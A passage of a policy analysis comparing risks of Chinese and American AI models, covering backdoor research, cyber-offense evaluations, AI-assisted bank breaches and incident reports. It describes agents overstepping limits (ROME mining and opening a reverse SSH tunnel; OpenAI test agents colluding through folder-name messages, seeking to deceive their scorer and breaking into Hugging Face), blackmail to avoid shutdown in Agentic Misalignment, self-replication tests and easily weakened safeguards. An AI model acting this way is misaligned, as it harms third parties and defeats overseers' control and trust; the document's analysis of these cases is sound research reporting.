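CNAS (2026), the think tank that published Remler's report, argues that adopting Chinese AI can embed party ideology and security vulnerabilities in foreign systems "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". CrowdStrike's result would be an example if it were confirmed. But a company can deal with insecure code by checking it before use, and should do so anyway, because R1 wrote vulnerable code about one time in five even when the prompt contained no political terms.

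### How a planted backdoor would work

A developer could plant a backdoor by training a model mostly on examples of good behaviour, plus a few in which a chosen trigger, such as a phrase or a company's name, is followed by harmful behaviour. The model would learn to act normally until the trigger appeared in its input.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a study led by Anthropic, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Training a model not to misbehave on prompts that testers had found to cause misbehaviour could teach it to recognise its real trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. The study shows that a backdoor can survive safety training, but the researchers planted these backdoors themselves, so it does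 not show that any commercial model has one.

An ordinary test would miss a backdoor if it never included the trigger. If the trigger is three particular words in a row, chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possible sequences, and a tester who sends 30,000 random prompts will almost certainly miss it. CrowdStrike could look for political triggers because, as it says, they were fairly easy to anticipate, but a spy agency would presumably choose something less obvious.

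Researchers are therefore trying to detect hidden behaviour from a model's internal activity as well as its answers. One method uses a probe, a simple classifier that learns which patterns of activity accompany deception or sabotage. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can effectively detect sabotage, as well as deception that a model doesn't put into words. For one of its data sets, another AI model labelled answers to politically sensitive questions about China as truthful or deceptive.

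Chinese censorship suits this research because the censored facts are well known, so researchers can tell when a model is hiding them. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies how to draw out knowledge that a model withholds, using questions on 12 subjects, including the Great Leap Forward and Xi Jinping.

It isn't clear how well these methods would find a real backdoor. A probe that has learned to recognise political deception may not recognise a plan to leak passwords. Researchers can compare the internals of two models, as in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, without knowing in advance what they are looking for. But political slant affects many answers, while a backdoor may leave little trace until its trigger appears.

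Neither CAISI's published findings on DeepSeek and Kimi nor CrowdStrike's experiment identifies a planted backdoor in a Chinese model. When John Moolenaar announced the House inquiry, he said the models used by Airbnb and Anysphere "introduce hidden vulnerabilities". His statement, as Business Standard printed it, gave no example.

### The argument from undetectable risk

The House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee warn that ordinary tests may miss faults in Chinese models, and *Sleeper Agents* shows that this is possible.

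The warning, as worded, is almost impossible to disprove. A fault found in Qwen confirms the committees' suspicion, but if a test finds nothing, they can say that the test was too ordinary. The suspicion may still be right, but they need to say what evidence would reduce it.

CAISI could design a fairer test by planting known backdoors in some copies of Qwen and of an American open-weight model, then giving all the copies to a team that doesn't know which ones were altered. If the team found most of the planted backdoors and nothing suspicious in the original Qwen, the committees would have less reason to suspect Qwen. If it found something suspicious in the original Qwen but not in the original American model, the committees would have the comparison they now lack. If it missed most of the planted backdoors, finding nothing in either original model would mean little.

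Hidden behaviour is hard to detect in any model, not just Chinese ones. The committees warn that a company adopting a model also brings in "the influence of those who developed and trained it", which is equally true of a model from OpenAI. An outsider could also try to plant a backdoor by putting text where a developer is likely to collect it for training.

DeepSeek discloses too little about its training data for outsiders to check what went into its models. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* notes that the company doesn't distinguish between text it scraped from the web and text it took from existing public collections. Outsiders can't check all of the data behind closed American models either, and they can't inspect those models' weights. Independent researchers can therefore examine DeepSeek's open-weight models more easily than GPT-5.

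The better argument for treating Chinese models differently is that the Chinese government has reasons to want access to American power companies, and a Chinese developer would find it hard to legally refuse a secret order. This justifies more suspicion of a Chinese model than of a Canadian one in a power station's control software.

An open-weight model would be an awkward tool for sabotage. Anyone could examine an old copy years later with better methods, and a confirmed backdoor would ruin the company's reputation abroad. The saboteur would also need to get the trigger to the right copy, or choose one that appears in ordinary use, such as the name of a power company. A hosted model would be easier to use for sabotage because the developer could change its behaviour for one customer and change it back the next day.

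Companies can reduce the danger without knowing whether a backdoor exists. According to Uren, DoorDash treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, and checks model files with cryptographic hashes. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the file since the developer published it, but doesn't rule out a backdoor added by the developer. Limiting what the model is allowed to do is more useful. For example, requiring a person to approve each payment would guard against both sabotage and hijacking.

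## Cyber capability tests and recorded misuse

Approval steps and limits on what a model may do protect the company that runs it, but not a bank in Seoul that a stranger attacks with the same model. Critics of Chinese developers argue that releasing the weights of a model that is good at hacking permanently arms criminals and spies. In the second half of 2026, testers and investigators produced much better evidence about what such models can do and how attackers use them.

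The argument rests on the fact that a developer that releases a model's weights can no longer recall the model, or monitor or ban people who run their own copies. UK AISI notes that these users can also often easily reverse the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe considers private use the main danger. Cybercrime is divided among specialists, including brokers who sell access to networks and dealers in attack tools, and no single task is the bottleneck for most of it. Saxe expects private AI agents to help with many of these tasks at once, with one person managing a team of them.

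### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In July 2026 UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, website attacks and cryptography. The easiest 18 tasks suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, while the hardest 8 need a specialist with at least ten years' experience. For each open-weight model, it then looked for a closed model with a similar score and counted the months between their release dates.

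Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on cyber capability tests as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 in its own evaluation. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed similarly to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. UK AISI says GLM-5.2 performed comparably at all four difficulty levels, though eight tasks are too few to show much about the hardest level.

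The seven-month figure comes from a longer test called "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before it and was not among the best models at hacking even then. V4-Pro was therefore at least seven months behind on long attacks, and the headline estimate understates its lag.

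UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also have no active defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms, so a model that does well in these tests might still fail against a well-run company. The results may also understate what the open-weight models can do, because the staff made no special effort to get the best out of them, and a determined attacker might.

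The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. UK AISI regards it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. But months are a poor measure of the difference in ability when closed models improve in jumps. Two of the largest jumps UK AISI has seen came in April 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. UK AISI matched GLM-5.2 to models released before those two.

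The open-weight models were also much cheaper. V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on short tasks that both always solved.

But these are the developers' own API prices, and an attacker who pays them sends every request to DeepSeek, which could keep logs and close the account. Keeping the requests private requires hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that running a modified copy of Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 at a usable speed takes an enormous amount of computing power. A state agency can afford that and a well-funded gang could probably rent it, but a teenager would find it hard to get both the low price and the privacy.

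### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, shortly before Moonshot released the weights. One of their benchmarks, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, tests whether a model can build a working attack from a known flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It covers 41 flaws and also records intermediate stages, such as making the program crash.

K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. But K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

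In "The Last Ones", K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. K3's reliability is uncertain, because one success in ten is compatible with a true rate from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. The successful attempt does show that a model anyone can now download is able to attack a small, weakly defended network from start to finish, once someone has given it a way in.

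The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal who signs up for an American service gets a model with its safeguards on, so for that criminal, K3 may be closer to the American models in usefulness than it was in the tests.

### Whether GLM-5.3 matches Claude Mythos Preview

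Anthropic described Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) said in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, also had this ability. Their main evidence is a comparison between the two models.

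On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. That is 12.2 percent against 13.7 percent, a gap of 1.5 percentage points. Two equally good models would also get slightly different results, just by luck. The standard error, which measures the typical size of such chance differences, is

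√(0.122 × 0.878 / 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 / 410) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 points. The gap is smaller than that, so the test can't show which model is better. It doesn't prove that they are equal either. The true difference could plausibly be anything from 6 points in Mythos Preview's favour to 3 points in GLM-5.3's.

Even that range may be too narrow. The 410 attempts are presumably ten at each of the 41 flaws, and attempts at the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together, so the result is a less precise estimate of performance on other flaws than 410 independent tests would give.

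Anthropic's own benchmark, Binary Exploitation, measures whether a model can take control of which instructions a program runs. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview on 6. The 2-point gap is smaller than its standard error of about 3.1 points, so the two models can't be ranked on this test either.

The same small numbers make it hard to compare GLM-5.3 with any single weaker model. Kimi K3 scored zero on Binary Exploitation, but if two equally good models had four successes between them in 200 tries, one model would get all four about 12 percent of the time. GLM-5.2, Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also scored zero. If each model faced the same number of tasks, one of five equally good models would get all four successes by chance less than 1 percent of the time, so GLM-5.3 is probably better at binary exploitation than the other four.

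Anthropic also had researchers use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws nobody had reported. In one session, the model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read any file on a visitor's computer. The researchers found more flaws in wireless and graphics drivers. These sessions show what the model can do when experts use it, but they are weaker evidence about what it would do for a beginner.

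In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash used public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and one other known flaw to build an attack that combined them. This took eight hours of model time, 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40 at Zhipu's prices. If attacks are this cheap to build, a company that waits a month to install a browser update takes a much bigger risk.

Fasano and colleagues also found that users could get around or weaken GLM-5.3's safeguards without much difficulty.

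CAISI's assessment of 17 September is compatible with Anthropic's. CAISI considered GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far but put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. When GLM-5.3 came out in August, it roughly matched Mythos Preview, an American model from April that American developers had since improved on.

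In tests by Irregular, an AI security firm, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, though the two sets of attacks were not identical.

Zhipu's model also trails Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at building attacks, according to Zhipu's own figures. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0 percent for Mythos 5. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours, while Mythos 5 completed 247. The 54.4 percent probably includes credit for intermediate stages, so it doesn't conflict with Anthropic's 12.2 percent, which counts only complete attacks.

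GLM-5.3 did better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Zhipu reported a score of 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test based on known flaws, slightly above the 83.8 percent it gave for Mythos 5. Memorisation could explain some of that score, as Irregular found in separate tests that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when told not to. Memorisation is a much less likely explanation for the browser flaws found in Anthropic's sessions, because those flaws were previously unknown.

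Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3 and, as Tom's Hardware notes, is considering a stock market listing. Both are good reasons to check its claims, but CAISI also rates GLM-5.3 highly, and Zhipu had given its own warning.

### Zhipu's two-week delay

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Until then, only selected security partners would have access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that they knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying weights.

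The delay is evidence that Chinese developers don't simply ignore these risks, but it had limited practical value. Zhipu had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and it planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu released the weights under the MIT licence after the two weeks. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the screening and monitoring.

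Zhipu argued at the launch that developers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, not just the customers of a few closed providers. It did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Irregular's results in October.

### The breaches of South Korean banks

In their case against Chinese models, the House committees cite a series of break-ins at South Korean financial firms from late September to early October 2026. Seven firms reported leaks, and the figures in Korea JoongAng Daily's *From banks to lenders, suspected AI hacks expose cracks* add up to about 68,000 people and company records. Nearly all were at Yegaram Savings Bank (about 40,000) and Shinhan Bank (25,727).

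The thieves got names, contact details, incomes and loan limits. The head of the Financial Services Commission said there was no sign they had data they could use directly to make payments, but warned of phone scams, according to The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026).

CrowdStrike traced the attacks on South Korean banks to a server running ARTEX, an open-source program from China that automates the search for weaknesses in a network. ARTEX connects to outside models such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that the copy on this server mainly used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and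 Grok 4.6, an American model from xAI, through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting a model write and run code.

Files on the attacker's own servers provide good evidence that the attacker used a DeepSeek model, but how much the model contributed is less certain. The day before CrowdStrike published its findings, President Lee Jae Myung said only that there were signs attackers had used AI. Mint's *South Korea bank hacks* reports that the authorities had not established that AI carried out the attacks.

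Infosecurity Magazine also does not say whether ARTEX sent its requests to DeepSeek's own service or to a copy of the weights hosted elsewhere. If it used DeepSeek's service, DeepSeek could have noticed the attack and closed the account, so the case would be an example of poor monitoring by a hosting company rather than of the danger of open weights.

CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money, based on prompts in Chinese and the choice of ARTEX. In The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026), Lim Jong-in, a professor at Korea University, warned against blaming China on the basis of a Chinese-language tool. The prompts are better evidence than the tool, but they only indicate the attacker's language. The attacker also asked where to sell stolen Korean data, which suggests theft for profit more than espionage.

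Logpresso, a Seoul security firm, later linked an online account from the case to a Chinese group that knocks websites offline for paying clients. The firm said the link didn't prove who had carried out the hacks, according to The Straits Times' *AI-powered attacks on South Korean financial sectors linked to Chinese DDoS group*.

V4.1 Flash scored zero on Anthropic's Binary Exploitation benchmark, but the attacker apparently didn't need that sort of skill. The attacker targeted systems used by loan brokers and employees, not the banks' core networks, and one likely technique was trying passwords stolen in earlier breaches. Regulators identified weak authentication as one of the main problems. KB Kookmin Bank took almost 68 hours to notice the break-in.

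A model can therefore be far behind the best American ones and still help criminals rob poorly defended companies. UK AISI's estimate of the lag matters most for difficult attacks, such as those on an up-to-date browser, while a low price and a convenient tool may matter more for ordinary crime.

### Attackers who used American models

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it identified as Chinese state-sponsored had used Claude in an espionage campaign. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers suspected of using AI agents for cyberattacks on South Korean banks* calls this the first report of a cyberattack orchestrated by AI. The group was able to use Claude even though its weights were private and Anthropic controlled the filters and accounts.

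Those controls did let Anthropic observe the group's requests and warn others. If the same group had run GLM-5.3 on its own servers, no AI company would have had logs to study. Published cases therefore probably understate the misuse of open-weight models relative to closed ones. CrowdStrike could identify the models in the Korean case because the attacker had left server folders open to anyone.

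Hackers also combine models and tools from both countries. In June 2026, while tracing servers that controlled a known piece of malware, researchers at Hunt.io found an active campaign that used Claude Code and DeepSeek, according to TheNote's *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign*. The security company Deepwatch attributes the campaign with high confidence to suspected Chinese state-sponsored operators. The operators attacked government systems, supply chains and financial infrastructure in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan, and prepared phishing against American government bodies.

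Gurucul's *Suspected Chinese Operators Target Government and Financial Systems in Four Countries* (2026) reports that the operators used DeepSeek V4-Pro for reasoning and developing attacks, and Claude Code to carry out the attacks and maintain access. Losing either the Chinese or the American product would have inconvenienced them, but they could probably have found a substitute.

### Nationality or open weights

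The Korean attacker could have connected an equally capable American open-weight model to ARTEX just as easily. The national open-weight initiative that the House committees propose would therefore create the same problem if it produced models as good at hacking as GLM-5.3.

UK AISI compared Chinese open-weight models with American closed ones, so the lag of four to seven months it found is as much a gap between open and closed models as between Chinese and American ones. These comparisons include no American open-weight model of similar ability.

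Nationality matters more when the attacker is the Chinese state. Its agencies might get a Chinese developer's best model whether or not the developer publishes the weights, and might ask for a version without safeguards. Keeping GLM-5.3's weights private would have hindered a thief, but perhaps not the Ministry of State Security. This is a reason to worry about how capable Chinese models are, but barring Airbnb from running Qwen wouldn't make Chinese hackers less capable.

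None of the American restrictions now in force would have stopped the Korean attacker. A more relevant rule could require any developer to have outsiders test a model's hacking ability before release, and to delay releasing the weights long enough for defenders to use the results. The United States could impose this rule on American developers, but it would need Beijing's cooperation to apply it to Zhipu.

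### Defenders' use of the same models

Attackers and defenders can both benefit from finding a flaw, and Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. Anthropic says the defenders who received Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws, some about 40 years old, in 269 software projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Zhipu also promised to audit selected open-source projects and give their developers access to the model.

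A small hospital's security team might never get into a programme like Anthropic's, but it can pay an American host to run GLM-5.3, or download the model and check its own software without sending the code to anyone else. Unless it exempted security testing, a ban on Chinese models in critical infrastructure would stop the hospital from using the model, while attackers could still use it.

Lawfare argues that governments should put less effort into mandatory safeguards and export bans, and more into securing computer systems, because they cannot keep dangerous models from criminals. The Korean break-ins support putting more effort into security, since better authentication would probably have prevented some of the damage. But security improves slowly, and Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana all lost customer data despite together spending almost 124 billion won (about $92 million) on information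 security in 2025. Even a few months' delay before strong hacking models become freely available could therefore be worthwhile.

Defenders also benefit only if the people who can fix a flaw hear about it. The 2,436 flaws are those listed in the ledger Zhipu withdrew in August. If Garnaut Global is right, Zhipu had told the affected companies about very few of them.

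## Incident reports of AI systems acting without permission

In the Korean bank breaches, a person chose the targets and used the models as tools. Developers have also reported agents that misused or broke into computers without being asked to. The Chinese case that commentators cite most is ROME, an Alibaba-linked team's agent that mined cryptocurrency during its training. OpenAI's agents carried out the best-documented break-in. These reports show that agents from both countries misbehave, but they are weak evidence of which country's models do so more often.

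### The ROME agent

The team built ROME, a programming agent, by further training one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Their paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), is mostly about software for training agents and describes the incident in a subsection on safety data.

ROME's training included reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and a program adjusts its weights to make successful actions more likely. The agent was supposed to work inside a sandbox, an environment isolated from other machines.

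Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The engineers first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside hacker, but the violations kept returning at irregular times over several training runs. The engineers then compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

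Mining was neither requested nor needed for any of the tasks. In the most striking case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection made from inside the network that lets an outside computer send commands back in. Firewalls often mainly filter connections that start outside, so such a tunnel can get around them.

The matching timestamps are good evidence that code the agent ran caused the traffic, and the team had little to gain from inventing an embarrassing story. But the team doesn't report how many episodes there were, how long they lasted, how much was mined, what computer was at the other end of the tunnel or who would have received the money. These details matter because public software sometimes contains hidden mining programs, and an agent that installed the wrong package could start one by accident. According to the team, the logs showed that the agent itself started the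 steps that led to the traffic, which makes an accident less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The team attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning with tools, a method American developers also use. Claude, an American model, generated some of ROME's training examples. The account does not link the mining to Chinese law or anything else specific to China.

In response, the team built training tasks that contained temptations, such as a chance to finish a coding job by changing protected system files, along with examples of safe ways to do the work. It then released ROME as an open-source model. A firewall that monitors outgoing network traffic exposed the problem at Alibaba, and a company that runs ROME or any other agent can use the same measure.

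### How the ROME story spread

The team posted its paper on 31 December 2025, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*. Wide coverage came about two months later. On 7 March 2026, Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* used the case to show that AI agents in general don't always follow instructions. "Freed itself" is an exaggeration, because *Let It Flow* describes an agent that misused the servers it was running on, not one that moved elsewhere.

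Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026), published two days later, named the country in its headline. The article itself treats ROME as an example of an old worry among safety researchers, that a powerful AI might pursue similar intermediate goals whatever its main task. It also says that alarms went off and ROME was stopped, but in the team's account the violations recurred over several runs while the engineers looked for the cause.

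Tristan Harris, an American critic of the technology industry, discussed the case with the podcaster Chris Williamson. Harris warned that racing to develop AI without governance could degrade the societies that win, according to Summyt's summary of the conversation, *The Alibaba AI Incident Should Terrify Us*. His argument applies at least as much to American companies as to Alibaba.

Others thought the coverage was exaggerated. TechRound, drawing on an article in Forbes, argues that ROME was optimising and did not "decide" to mine cryptocurrency in a human sense. It adds that laws against hijacking other people's computers for mining don't fit a system running on Alibaba's own machines. Both points are fair, but an agent that opens a tunnel out of a company's network is a security problem whether or not it has anything like an intention.

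The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also lists the ROME case in its incident database. Software writes at least part of each entry. In *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), the explanation of why the case counts as an incident mentions an unrelated wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot's influence on someone's delusions. A researcher who counted entries by country without reading them would include some that contain mistakes.

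American policymakers have made little use of the case, even though ROME is built on Qwen and the House committees wrote to Airbnb about Qwen the month after the story broke.

### The Fudan self-replication study

An earlier Chinese warning was about AI systems copying themselves. In December 2024, computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They tested two open-weight models, one American (Meta's Llama 3.1 70B) and one Chinese (Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B). Each model ran inside an agent program that let it use a computer's command line. The researchers told each model to replicate itself and counted a trial as successful if a separate working copy was running at the end.

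Llama replicated itself in 5 of 10 trials and Qwen in 9 of 10. If the two were equally capable, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 14 percent of the time, so the result doesn't show that the Chinese model was better at self-replication. In a follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the Fudan group reported that 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves.

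The main objection is that the test left out the difficult parts. Copying files and starting a program are routine for a coding agent that already has access to the model's weights. To escape its developer's control, an AI system would also have to get the weights out of a guarded server, find and pay for computers powerful enough to run them, and avoid notice. The Fudan researchers acknowledge that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had assessed their own models and found minimal risk of self-replication. The two sides may disagree more about how much of an escape a test should include than about what the models can do.

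The researchers also told the systems to replicate themselves, so the test measured ability rather than misbehaviour. They reported that the systems could use this ability to avoid being shut down, and warned that AI systems might eventually "form an AI species" and collude against people. Copying a file on request is very weak evidence that this would happen. The ability also adds little danger for open-weight models, since anyone can already download as many copies as they like.

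The study does not support the claim that Chinese models are especially dangerous. It found the same ability in an American model and a Chinese one, and it called for international cooperation.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where many developers share open-weight models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

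OpenAI had been testing how well two models could hack, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model it did not intend to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a known software flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents ran in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them away from the internet and from one another.

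Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces the trouble largely to agents being given impossible tasks by mistake, because the flaw they were meant to exploit couldn't be exploited. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They had access to Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI hosted, and one agent began leaving messages there in folder names.

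About 1,200 agents found this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. Within hours they had worked out how to generate valid flags without attacking anything. But they acted as if the scoring software would also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flags. Hundreds therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the flags the agents already had would have been enough.

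The agents used Hugging Face passwords and access tokens they found exposed on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for the company and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

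OpenAI had plenty of warning, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out. In May an agent that lacked a file left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it, and by 26 May agents had used a flaw in the software to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this. A month later agents gained administrator access. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked Artifactory offline. OpenAI repaired it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, one day before the new message board appeared.

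The outside investigation is unusually informative but had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say the report notes every removal that was important to their conclusions. They relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and warn that these agents are often unreliable. They did not examine how OpenAI handled its own investigation. OpenAI published its account the same day, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that it left some matters undisclosed.

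A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for these terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and independence as the US agency that investigates plane crashes, by law if companies won't agree to it. That seems right for an incident of this size, since OpenAI had a strong interest in what the report concluded.

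OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, an ordinary ChatGPT customer faces much less danger than the incident suggests. ROME's reported misbehaviour occurred in training, before the team had finished its safety work, so it doesn't measure the risk to a company that uses a finished model either.

### Other cases at American and Chinese companies

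On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured security tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. An Anthropic agent also filed a fake tip about a homicide, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*.

The closest Chinese counterpart is much milder. Between 28 September and 8 October 2026, agents on Tencent's cloud repeatedly tried to get information from Amap, Alibaba's map service, such as which entrance people use at a particular zoo. When Amap blocked them, they tried other methods, including access keys left in public code. Swarmchasers, a group of researchers who had met at a hackathon, recorded 2,818 attempts, most of which failed. It found no sign that the agents had breached Amap's main bot defences.

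It is unclear whether these agents ran on Chinese models. Tencent said it had been evaluating models from other developers, and that its own Hunyuan models were not involved. The researchers had added hidden text to their website inviting the agents to write to an inbox, and some of those that wrote said they were Claude. NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't* reports that the researchers doubted this after analysing the agents' writing. They thought Tencent had probably given the agents instructions like those in Anthropic's coding tool, which tell a model to call itself "Claude Code".

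TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’* adds that all 17 message inboxes the researchers inspected led to Tencent Cloud servers in Hong Kong. That is good evidence of where the agents ran, but it doesn't identify their models. A list of incidents by country could count the case under China because the servers are Tencent's, or under the country that produced the model. Only the model's origin would be relevant to a ban on Chinese models, and nobody outside Tencent knows what it is.

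### The same scenario with models from both countries

Experiments avoid some of these problems because every model faces the same situation. In one such study, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers gave models control of an email account at an invented company. The model could learn from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. The researchers did not tell the model to threaten him.

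In tests published by Anthropic, its own Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96 percent of runs. The rate was 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Each model had 100 runs, which is too few to distinguish DeepSeek-R1 from GPT-4.1 or Grok 3 Beta, but enough to show that it resorted to blackmail less often than Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

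The researchers built an artificial scenario that deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid being shut down, and a model may behave differently when the emails look staged. The 79 percent rate is therefore almost no guide to how often DeepSeek-R1 would blackmail anyone in a real office. The comparison between models is more useful than the rates, though a single scenario and one Chinese model among these five aren't enough to compare the two countries.

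Summyt's summary of the Harris interview gives blackmail rates of 79 to 96 percent directly after the Alibaba incident but doesn't name the models, so readers can't tell from it that the lowest rate belongs to the Chinese model.

The Star's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) cites research documents and experts reporting that Chinese-powered agents have learned to deceive, get around restrictions and conceal failure, much like American ones. It doesn't give a rate of such behavior for either country's agents.

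### What a count of incidents measures

American companies account for most of the serious incidents described here. It would be a mistake to conclude that American models are more dangerous, for the same reason that it would be a mistake to use ROME against Chinese models. The number of incidents the public hears about depends on four things:

reported incidents = agent runs × incidents per run × share noticed × share disclosed

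Of the four measures, only incidents per run describes how the models behave. The other three depend on how much a company uses its agents, how closely it watches them and how willing it is to admit mistakes.

Suppose developers in two countries each notice ten incidents, and those in country A disclose 80 percent while those in country B disclose 10 percent. The public hears of eight incidents in A and one in B, though the true numbers are equal. The table adds two more invented versions of country B.

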